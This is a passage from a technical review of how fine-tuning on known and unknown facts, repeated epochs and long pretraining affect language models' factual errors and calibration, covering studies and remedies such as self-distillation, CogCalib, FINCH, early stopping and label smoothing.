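accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

For a training set that is half Unknown, it predicts a drop of about 4 points as the model goes from learning none of the Unknown examples to learning all of them. The measured drop between the two stopping points was 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

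However, training on the most familiar facts worked less well than training on partly known ones. Models trained on MaybeKnown facts reached 43.6% overall, against 40.5% for those trained on HighlyKnown facts, because they did better on other partly known facts.

The researchers also tried replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were Unknown and training was stopped early, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% at epoch 50. All these results come from one model, partly because sorting the data took more than 15 million model runs.

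Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and only the two extreme categories. They trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. Without the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85–86% with the Unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

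### Why new facts displace old ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested three possible reasons for this loss. First, fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, so the model might learn to answer without any basis. The harm should then be similar whatever the new facts are about. Second, the model might run short of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. The harm would then grow with the number of new facts. Third, new facts might interfere with old ones about similar things, because a model represents similar names in similar ways.

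To test whether limited capacity alone explains why a model loses old facts when it learns new ones, researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, which combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with identifiers it fell by no more than 4 points at any scale. Capacity alone can't explain this difference, because the number of new facts was the same.

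They also created intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of each realistic name with random tokens. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented names and of real cities, measured before fine-tuning.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
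| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory explains the ordering. Each subject has a vector k, called its key, and each answer has a vector u. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of any answer y for Milan by approximately

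η × ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. When it is large, a lesson about Bergadena also pushes Milan towards Greece, and the model forgets the fact about Milan once Greece's score overtakes Italy's. An identifier has less overlap with Milan, so the same lesson has less effect.

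Under this account, facts with a large logit margin should also survive better, because a competing answer's logit must rise more to overtake the correct one. Consistent with this, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, compared with about 13 points for HighlyKnown facts measured from the same starting point. If interference shrinks the margin before it changes the answer, many of the resulting errors might have low confidence. Kaplan and colleagues did not record the model's confidence, so their experiment can't confirm this.

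The evidence for interference is strong, but it doesn't rule out copied behaviour. Random identifiers look unlike anything in an ordinary question, so a model could learn to make up answers about them without doing the same for real places. The results for the intermediate names fit that explanation too. Gekhman and colleagues also found that the harm spread to types of question absent from training. For example, a model trained on the locations of places became worse at naming the founders of organisations. The harm per Unknown fact was smaller for these questions, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3, but interference between similar subjects doesn't obviously explain this spread. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that points to a broader effect, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant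 contexts.

Copied behaviour probably matters more for questions whose answers the model never knew, which Kaplan and colleagues leave out of their definition of hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and others in which models' responses to unfamiliar questions resembled the responses given for unfamiliar examples in the training data. That would explain why training on "I don't know" responses works.

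### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If fine-tuning has to add new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one epoch and freeze a copy of it, called the teacher. They then train the original on all the facts while penalising it for moving away from the teacher's output probabilities:

loss = loss on the example answers + λ × KL(teacher, model)

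The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at 90.8% held-out accuracy, compared with 78.0% under ordinary fine-tuning. It still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning.

Methods that limit how far the model's weights can move were much less effective than self-distillation, leaving held-out accuracy at 80–83% at their best settings. In a separate test with invented places, matching the teacher on only its 76 most likely tokens worked as well as matching the whole vocabulary, while matching 76 random tokens had no effect. The useful information therefore lies in the probabilities of the plausible answers. Because self-distillation keeps those probabilities close to the teacher's, it might also limit how much the model's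 confidence grows, but the experiments didn't test this.

A developer who wants to teach only a format or style can freeze part of the model instead. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which store much of the factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the small model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and held-out accuracy ended at 93.1%. Training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. The method may not scale simply to larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report that training all the attention layers in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models still caused forgetting, so they had to train just one component of those layers.

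Both remedies also worked when the researchers fine-tuned the small model on more realistic data, 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. An AI judge rated responses slightly worse after attention-only training, but not after self-distillation. The accuracy test had only 229 factual questions, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

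### Why familiar material produces overconfidence

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the same sorting method to study confidence. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal-sized training sets from OpenBookQA, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions, with six different mixes of known and unknown questions. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose. Even replacing one-fifth of a set of only unknown questions with known ones increased ECE.

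When the model trained only on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while average confidence kept rising. Accuracy and confidence rose together when it trained only on unknown questions. The confidence of the model trained on unknown questions also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 at step 600, against 0.77 for the model trained on known questions. At that step, the model trained on known questions averaged above 85% confidence on both its right and its wrong answers.

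The loss function may explain this. If a model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.80, raising that to 0.99 cuts the log loss from 0.22 to 0.01 without correcting anything. On known questions, training can lower the loss only by raising confidence in this way. On unknown questions, training first has to lower the probability of the model's most probable wrong answer, so rising confidence is more likely to come with better answers. Repeated passes over the data allow confidence to rise further.

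Wang and colleagues found the same effect on ECE in three other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They also found it on mathematics questions, on medical questions with free-text answers, and when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. But deleting known questions from an ordinary training set did not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on ARC-Challenge, another science test, and made it worse on OpenBookQA.

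### CogCalib

The remedy proposed by Wang and colleagues, CogCalib, keeps all the data but treats known examples differently:

loss = log loss + I × α × calibration penalty

I is 1 if the model already seems to know the answer and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Prompting the model repeatedly during training would take too long, so CogCalib counts an example as known if its log loss is below a threshold. As training progresses, it resets the threshold by testing the model on a small set of questions and finding the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones. This classification agreed with the model's actual performance about 99% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 84% of the time on free-text ones.

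Any of three existing penalties can be used. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the right answer slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the alternatives. A margin-based version penalises only logit gaps above a set size. The third favours less concentrated probabilities in general. The table gives results, in percent, for Llama 3 8B with label smoothing.

| Test | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, CogCalib | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, CogCalib |
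|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 2.5 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 4.8 | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| Winogrande, small | 20.5 | 8.9 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Winogrande, medium | 14.8 | 4.1 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| BoolQ | 9.5 | 2.0 | 90.1 | 90.2 |

ECE fell by more than half on every test, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. This is good evidence that training can reduce overconfidence without changing how many answers are wrong. The sorting also matters, since applying the same penalty to every example reduced accuracy. Some overconfidence remained on unfamiliar subjects. On psychology questions, the model trained on OpenBookQA had an ECE of 14.8%, down from 23.4%.

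It is less clear that CogCalib beats temperature scaling, which reduced ECE on OpenBookQA only to 9.9%, a surprisingly weak result for a method that chooses its temperature on similar questions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, temperature scaling also appears to raise OpenBookQA accuracy from 90.6% to 91.6%. Temperature scaling cannot change a fixed model's accuracy, so the two figures probably come from different runs or different scoring. The main evaluation also measures only accuracy and ECE, so it does not show whether CogCalib makes confidence better at identifying errors.

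### Other ways to allow for what a model knows

Other methods focus on the unfamiliar part of the data. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) splits long example answers into separate claims and estimates how uncertain the model is about each. It then removes the most uncertain quarter and has a language model rewrite the rest. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the edited version of one dataset raised the share of true claims in the biographies it wrote from 50% to 71%. The biographies also became less informative, winning fewer comparisons against those of a reference model. The larger Qwen 2.5 14B gained only 5 points in truthfulness.

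These models trained for only three epochs, so stopping early does not always prevent the harm. Gekhman and colleagues used short answers with one fact each, and long answers with many unfamiliar details may cause this harm sooner. Wu and colleagues also offer a version that keeps the original answer in full and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about, to warn the reader.

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) instead reduces a model's confidence in poorly supported statements as it learns them. It labels the riskier sentences in the training answers and adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) to the tokens that state facts in those sentences, where p is the probability the model assigns to the training token. The penalty applies only if that token is the model's top choice and would remain so after the intended reduction. Like CogCalib, PRISM is therefore designed to lower confidence without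 changing the answer, but it targets facts with weak support rather than facts the model has mastered. PRISM improved factual scores in the models tested, though it worked best with a small penalty.

A gentler approach changes as little of the model's own output as possible, which should limit how much training disturbs its ability to distinguish familiar facts from unfamiliar ones. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, sample a response from the model, correct only the answer if it is wrong, and train only on that answer.

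### Do errors and confidence really move in opposite directions?

Together, the two main experiments suggest that fine-tuning on unknown facts leads to more errors but better calibration than fine-tuning on known facts.

| | Fact recall | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned |
| Test questions | Only those the model already knew | All |
| Training with unknown material | Accuracy falls from 93% to 78% | Accuracy and confidence rise together; AUROC 0.85 |
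| Training on known material only | Accuracy stays near 96% | Accuracy levels off, confidence keeps rising; AUROC 0.77 |

The fact-recall column doesn't cover confidence. The science column comes from the experiment that measured calibration, but it doesn't clearly show the expected increase in errors from unknown material. Accuracy moved irregularly across the six mixes used by Wang and colleagues, and it rose consistently when they deleted known questions from ordinary training sets.

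The choice of test questions explains part of this. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had always got right, so accuracy had little room to rise. On an ordinary test set, new right answers can offset the losses.

"Unknown" also means something different in a multiple-choice test. A model guessing among four options would be right about a quarter of the time, so one that never gets a question right probably has a firm preference for a wrong option. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) describes such confident errors as resistant to correction during fine-tuning, which would fit the slow, parallel rise of accuracy and confidence. Correcting them may also teach the model something it can use on other science questions, whereas learning where one town is doesn't help it locate another. Training against a model's own confident answers may also make it less confident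 overall, which would improve the calibration of an overconfident model even if it learned nothing.

Studies that measure both properties in one training run are more informative, and their results are more mixed. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on trivia questions. Before each answer, they asked the model whether it could answer correctly, and took the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its confidence. On held-out questions, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.69 to 0.52, little better than chance. On the training questions, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but AUROC still fell, from 0.70 to 0.46.

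This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the trivia training set mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the model could already answer about two-thirds of them. The measure of confidence also differs, which can matter a great deal. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 confidence measures across six models and three datasets and found that the best one could change from one epoch to the next.

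Fu and colleagues also showed that training can change the two properties separately. In a wider test of seven models, teaching facts raised accuracy in all of them but lowered AUROC in six. Further training on the yes-or-no question alone then raised AUROC above its original level in every model and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B ended with accuracy 7 points higher and AUROC 0.10 higher than at the start.

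Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of new facts in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They trained Qwen3 4B on biographies of fictional authors, which it could not have known. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, then fell by 13.9 points, and it became 9.8 points worse at picking out the false answer from a pair. Calibration also worsened, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The score rose by 14.7 points on a 100-point scale, where lower is better.

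However, the Brier score also rises when accuracy falls. If the model had stated 95% confidence throughout, the squared error for each answer that changed from right to wrong would have risen from 0.0025 to 0.9025. A 13.9-point loss of accuracy would then add about 12.5 points to the Brier score, which is most of the increase. The model would still have become more overconfident, but only because its accuracy fell while its confidence stayed the same.

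FINCH, the remedy proposed by Prashant and colleagues, helps to separate the two effects because it prevented most of the new errors but much less of the damage to calibration. They proved that the forgetting caused by one training step is limited mainly by the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. FINCH therefore takes smaller steps when the loss is high, as it is when the model is first trained on unfamiliar facts. The model learned the new biographies about as well with FINCH as without it (83.3% accuracy against 83.5%), but lost only 2.6 points on TruthfulQA. Its Brier score still rose by 9.1 points. By the same calculation, lost accuracy would explain only about 2.3 of those points, unless many answers changed from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

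## What too many passes over the training data do

Developers often fine-tune a model for several epochs, so it trains on each example more than once. Accuracy on new questions tends to level off after the first few passes, but confidence can keep rising long after that because of the loss function.

### Why confidence keeps rising

Supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss, also known as cross-entropy. If z_j is the logit of token j and y is the token in the example answer, the loss on that token is

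loss = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σₖ e^(z_k)

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂loss/∂z_j = p_j − t_j

where t_j, the target, is 1 for the example token and 0 for every other token. This is a "one-hot" target, and the gradient is simply the predicted probability minus the target. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 0 or 1 while the logits are finite, so the gradient never reaches zero. Training keeps pushing the example token's logit up and the others down, even when that token is already far ahead.

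The table shows a choice between two options at increasing logit margins. The last row assumes that the top option is right on 70% of new questions at every margin.

| Logit margin | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.993 |
| Gradient on its logit, if it is the target | −0.27 | −0.05 | −0.007 |
| Loss if it is right | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Loss if it is wrong | 1.31 | 3.05 | 5.01 |
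| Average loss on new questions | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.51 |

The gradient that widens the margin between the two logits shrinks as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero. If small gradient steps adjust the logits directly, raising the margin from 3 to 5 takes nearly seven times as many steps as raising it from 1 to 3.

This derivation covers only the training examples, but the model uses the same weights for new questions, so larger margins can carry over to them. If they do, the model in the table gives the same answers at a margin of 3 as at a margin of 1, but its overconfidence grows from 3 points to 25 and its average loss rises by half. The loss would rise even if accuracy improved somewhat, because at a margin of 3, accuracy would have to exceed 81% to bring the average loss below its earlier value of 0.61. A rising loss on held-out questions therefore doesn't necessarily mean more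 wrong answers.

Overconfidence can't be detected on the training examples, because after enough epochs the model gets nearly all of them right and 99% confidence is well calibrated there. Pretraining, by contrast, typically uses each text only once, which keeps the training loss close to the loss on new text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that minimizing this loss should leave a base model well calibrated. If the model were right on only 60% of the questions it answered with 70% confidence, lowering its confidence on them would be an easy way to reduce the loss, so training should make that correction.

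### A rising loss with improving accuracy

*Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023), published on the website of the research group fast.ai, describes fine-tuning a model for a competition with five-option science questions. The training loss dropped abruptly at the end of each epoch, from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first and from 0.5 to under 0.2 after the second. Howard and Whitaker concluded that the model was memorising questions it had seen only once or twice.

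In another three-epoch run, the loss on held-out questions jumped in the last epoch, when the model began making highly confident predictions on the training questions. But the competition score, MAP@3, kept improving. Under MAP@3, the model ranks three options and gets full credit if the first is right, half if the second is and a third if the third is. Howard and Whitaker interpreted the rising loss as overconfidence, not as overfitting in any practical sense. They wrote that "it's fine if the model is over-confident", since people generally care about accuracy.

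They inferred the overconfidence from the loss and did not measure calibration, but the arithmetic above makes their reading plausible. A two-epoch run, in which the held-out loss rose early in the second epoch and then fell, also supports it. The model had seen the later batches at a low learning rate and remembered them less well, so its high confidence raised its loss on them, and training reduced that confidence again.

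Their remark holds when only the order of the options within each question matters, as in the competition or in a product that always gives its top answer and never shows or uses a probability. It fails when someone acts on the confidence. Suppose a clinic sends every answer below 75% confidence to a doctor. Using the model in the table, it would send all the answers at a margin of 1 and none at a margin of 3, though 30% of the answers are wrong in both cases. MAP@3 also doesn't measure whether confidence still separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, because it compares options only within a single question.

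### Ten epochs of mathematics

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They compared the model's accuracy and calibration after 3 epochs and after 10.

| | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a similar test | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| ECE on GSM8K | 0.145 | 0.204 |
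| GSM8K accuracy with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less similar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |

Seven more epochs of training left accuracy on similar problems almost unchanged but made the model more overconfident, with most of its solutions above 0.9 confidence. This comes close to separating overconfidence from hallucination. However, confidence was measured as the average token probability over the whole solution, so it mostly reflects the model's confidence in its wording and steps, and only partly its confidence in the final answer.

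Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level on the GSM8K example solutions. A problem can have many valid solutions, but the training data usually shows one, and training lowers the probability of every alternative. A model can therefore assign the example solution a very low probability and still reach the right answer by another route. Losing these alternatives hurts performance when a model gets several attempts. When Ruan and colleagues drew three or more solutions per problem, the 3-epoch model was more likely to get at least one right, because its attempts varied more.

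The losses on less similar tests are less certain. Nearly half of the average drop comes from one test, the STEM questions of the exam benchmark MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of these failures may be answers in the wrong format.

A learning rate ten times lower delayed the rise in perplexity but did not prevent it. After 20 epochs at that rate, perplexity had reached 16 and GSM8K accuracy was still above 70%. The pattern also appeared in code generation and in graduate-level science questions. On the science questions, perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5 between epochs 2 and 10, while accuracy went from 21.6% to 25.0%. Among Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the pattern was stronger in the larger ones.

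### Different confidence scores, different drifts

*Confident in a Confidence Score* tracked individual answers over ten epochs of fine-tuning on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. It focused on two confidence scores. One is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The other compares several answers produced with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

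Token probabilities tended to drift towards overconfidence. Between the first epoch and the end of training, answers that gained confidence while losing quality outnumbered those that lost confidence while gaining quality in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, at 51% of answers against 12%. Flan-T5, an older and much smaller model, showed the opposite pattern on all three tasks. The dropout score appeared to drift towards underconfidence, falling on answers whose quality had improved.

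Most gains in confidence came without better answers. From one epoch to the next, Llama's token probabilities rose on 53% of its reading-comprehension answers. Only 8% of all answers gained both confidence and quality, while 45% gained confidence but stayed the same or fell in quality. Across all the combinations, confidence rose on between 51% and 68% of answers per epoch, so the drift is gradual. "Overconfident" here describes how confidence changed relative to quality, not how average confidence compared with accuracy.

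A broader comparison used early stopping instead of a fixed ten epochs. It measured how well confidence scores ranked answers by quality, across 216 combinations of model, task and score. Fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant).

The even split may be misleading, because some scores seem to have the wrong sign. On a set of factual questions, fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 14B lowered the AUROC of token probability from 0.687 to 0.553 and raised that of token entropy from 0.317 to 0.461. Entropy measures uncertainty, so a low value should count as high confidence. With its sign reversed, its AUROC would fall from 0.683 to 0.539, in line with token probability, but the study counts the change as an improvement. The dropout score may have the same problem. It measures how much the answers vary, and its ranking performance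 almost always changes in the opposite direction to that of token probability. Its apparent underconfidence could therefore be growing agreement between answers, misread as falling confidence. The upward drift in token probabilities would not be affected by these sign errors.

### Hyperfitting

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, took overtraining to an extreme by fine-tuning several models for 20 epochs on only 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the training loss was close to zero. The models then continued news, encyclopedia and fiction texts, always picking the most likely token, and people compared the continuations with the original human text.

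| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the top token | 48.4% | 74.4% |
| Perplexity on human text | 13.1 | 103 |
| Long continuations rated at least as good as the original | 25.6% | 42.9% |

The model's held-out loss had become far worse, and its predictions stayed sharp even when they were wrong. Yet people preferred its writing. Much of the gain came from reducing repetition, which is common when a model always picks the most likely token. The unmodified model reached 38.5% when it sampled its tokens instead, and on shorter texts it did as well as the hyperfitted one. The hyperfitted models also rarely copied their training passages, with fewer than 2% of their texts sharing a run of more than ten tokens with the training data.

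Lowering a model's temperature sharpens its predictions, as hyperfitting does, but *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that it did not reproduce hyperfitting's gain in diversity, even when its entropy matched the hyperfitted model's. Hyperfitting also changes which tokens rank highest, mostly in the last block of the network. Raising the temperature could therefore make a hyperfitted model less confident, but it couldn't restore the original model's token rankings.

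Hyperfitting shows that the same training can produce both extreme confidence and better text. It is weak evidence about hallucination, because the judges chose the text they preferred and did not check facts. But when Carlsson and colleagues trained Llama on the same passages in a different order, about 30% of its top predictions changed, so the order of the data partly determined which predictions the model became confident in. This matters little in a story, which can continue in many ways, but if the two models confidently gave different birthdays for the same person, at least one would be wrong.

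### How overtraining might join the two faults

Real fine-tuning datasets usually mix familiar and unfamiliar material, and Wang and colleagues call known data "ubiquitous" in them. The experiments on each kind suggest how training on a mixture for many epochs could produce both hallucination and overconfidence. The sequence described next is an inference from separate studies, none of which tracked all of it.

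In the early epochs, familiar examples mainly raise the model's confidence, as they did for Wang and colleagues, and they change the model little after that. If the model gives a familiar answer a probability of 0.99 and an unfamiliar one 0.05, the gradient on the answer's logit has a magnitude of 0.01 for the familiar example and 0.95 for the unfamiliar one, which is 95 times as large. From then on, unfamiliar facts cause most of the changes to the weights, and learning them displaces some of the old facts, so accuracy falls after confidence has already risen.

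For example, a model might start with 80% accuracy and 80% average confidence. If the familiar examples raise its confidence to 95%, it becomes overconfident by 15 points without making more errors. If the unfamiliar examples then lower its accuracy to 70% while its confidence stays at 95%, the gap grows to 25 points, and it makes 30 errors per hundred questions instead of 20.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that confidence does not fall. If interference produces mostly low-confidence errors, average confidence would fall along with accuracy, and the errors would be easy to spot. The trivia experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests otherwise, but it measured confidence before the model answered. The mathematics results also suggest that the second stage does not always occur. Accuracy on similar problems held up for ten epochs, perhaps because a method for solving problems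 is harder to displace than an isolated fact.

An experiment could test the account directly by recording accuracy, average confidence and AUROC at every epoch, then repeating the run once without the familiar examples and once without the unfamiliar ones. Removing the familiar examples should weaken the early rise in confidence, and removing the unfamiliar ones should prevent the late loss of accuracy.

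### When to stop

Early stopping means ending training when a score on held-out data stops improving. It suits both overconfidence and hallucination, because confidence keeps growing with more epochs and models learn unfamiliar facts late. The choice of score matters. Ruan and colleagues compared stopping at the lowest held-out perplexity with stopping at the highest held-out accuracy, using LoRA and PiSSA, two methods that train a small set of added weights.

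| Method and stopping rule | Epoch chosen | Accuracy, similar tests | Accuracy, less similar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, perplexity | 2 | 51.7% | 70.6% |
| LoRA, accuracy | 9 | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| PiSSA, perplexity | 2 | 48.5% | 65.5% |
| PiSSA, accuracy | 10 | 51.4% | 65.5% |

Using accuracy to decide when to stop training selects a late and probably overconfident model, because accuracy doesn't reflect confidence. Perplexity does, but it also penalises valid solutions that differ from the example, so using it can stop training too soon. With PiSSA, stopping early this way lowered scores by 3 points on similar tests and didn't improve them on the others. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or choosing the most accurate version of the model among those whose perplexity is within a set range.

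Averaging the weights of the 3-epoch and 10-epoch models produced a merged model that scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the less similar tests, better than either original model. These scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether merging also corrects the overconfidence.

Some theory supports the habit of stopping after a few epochs. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove that a suitably stopped model approaches the function it is meant to learn, with a bound on the squared error that halves when the number of examples quadruples. But their proof concerns models that predict a number and are trained with squared error. The gradient of that loss vanishes once the prediction equals the target, whereas cross-entropy keeps pushing the target's probability higher, so the result can't be used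 to draw conclusions about confidence.

Early stopping only limits the damage. After 3 epochs, the mathematics model already had an ECE of 0.145.

### Softer targets

Another remedy is label smoothing, which CogCalib applies only to familiar examples. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the right answer below 1, so the logit margin stops growing at a finite value. With two options and a target of 0.9 for the right one, training raises the margin until it reaches 2.2 and lowers it if it is higher.

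A fixed target of 0.9 is the right confidence only if the model answers 90% of new questions correctly. If it answers 70% correctly, a model that matches the target is overconfident by 20 points. In text generation, ordinary label smoothing also gives nearly all of the remaining 10% to tokens that make no sense in context, because it spreads that probability evenly across the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token gets a probability of about one in a million.

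Soft-label distillation takes the spread from a larger model, the teacher, which gives more probability to plausible alternatives. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, argue that one-hot targets encourage hallucination by treating every alternative as wrong. They added a second term to the usual loss, with weight α, that pulls the model towards the teacher's probabilities. Setting the combined gradient to zero shows what the model is really learning to match:

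target = (one-hot target + α × teacher's probability) / (1 + α)

If the teacher gives the example token a probability of 0.6, the combined target for that token is 0.996 at a weight of α = 0.01, 0.96 at 0.1, 0.80 at 1 and 0.64 at 10. Nguyen and colleagues tried all four weights, and the two smaller ones hardly soften the target.

Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on general instructions and tested on whether their news summaries stuck to the source article. This is a narrower question than whether a statement is true. The clearest gain was for Llama 2 7B at α = 10, where one automatic measure of consistency rose from 73.8% to 76.2% on BBC articles, but another fell from 91.2% to 89.7%. Most changes were about as small as the variation between training runs, so the evidence that softer targets reduce hallucination is weak. The main results don't include calibration,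 which should benefit most if the argument is right.

Ruan and colleagues kept the one-hot target but multiplied each token's loss by 1 − p, so that tokens the model already predicts well count for less. After 10 epochs, perplexity was less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning, GSM8K accuracy was the same, and accuracy on the less similar tests was 60.9% instead of 58.1%. The reweighting works against inflated confidence on familiar material, but gives relatively more weight to unfamiliar material. FINCH, from the previous section, does the opposite by taking smaller steps when the loss is high. If the account of mixed data above is right, reweighting could make the model forget old facts faster when the training set contains many new ones. Ruan and colleagues tested it on mathematics, where that risk is smaller.

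### Pretraining for too long

"Overtraining" can also refer to pretraining, where the problem is different. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers released versions from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after the same kind of instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a science test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

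They explain this by the models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. In smaller models they trained from scratch, adding a fixed amount of random noise to the weights did more harm the longer pretraining had lasted, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Beyond some point, the extra harm outweighs what the base model gained from more data.

The sensitivity may come from lowering the learning rate, as developers usually do towards the end of pretraining, rather than from the number of tokens. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and climbed steeply once the rate began to fall. In the smaller model, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence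 is correlational. They also found that a low learning rate during fine-tuning preserved more of the base model's abilities, even when they compared models with the same training loss.

The two studies' main experiments measured benchmark scores, loss or perplexity, and changes inside the models, but not confidence. Their results suggest that long pretraining can lead to more errors after fine-tuning, but they don't show whether the model becomes correspondingly less confident.

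Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, tracked confidence from pretraining into fine-tuning. They pretrained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures, then gave each model the same five epochs of fine-tuning. For each of 20 benchmarks, they tested whether the mixtures that produced the most confident base models also produced the most confident fine-tuned ones.

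| Average correlation, before and after fine-tuning | 240 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy | 0.51 | 0.60 |

In the smaller model, the pretraining data strongly affected confidence after fine-tuning, especially on commonsense and science questions. The effect was much weaker in the larger model, even though accuracy carried over better. With only two sizes and nine mixtures, the trend is tentative, but it gives little support to the idea that pretraining data fixes a model's later confidence. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of confidence. If fine-tuning raised the confidence of all nine models by 20 points, the correlation would be 1, even if that increase made every model overconfident.

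## How preference training makes wrong answers look certain

Raters in preference training may reward a confident tone as well as accuracy, so the training can teach a model to sound certain. It can also raise the token probabilities behind an answer too short to have a tone, such as a single name. The evidence on tone is older and fairly consistent. Studies of token probabilities have found very large effects, but it is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from preference training.

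### A penalty for expressing doubt

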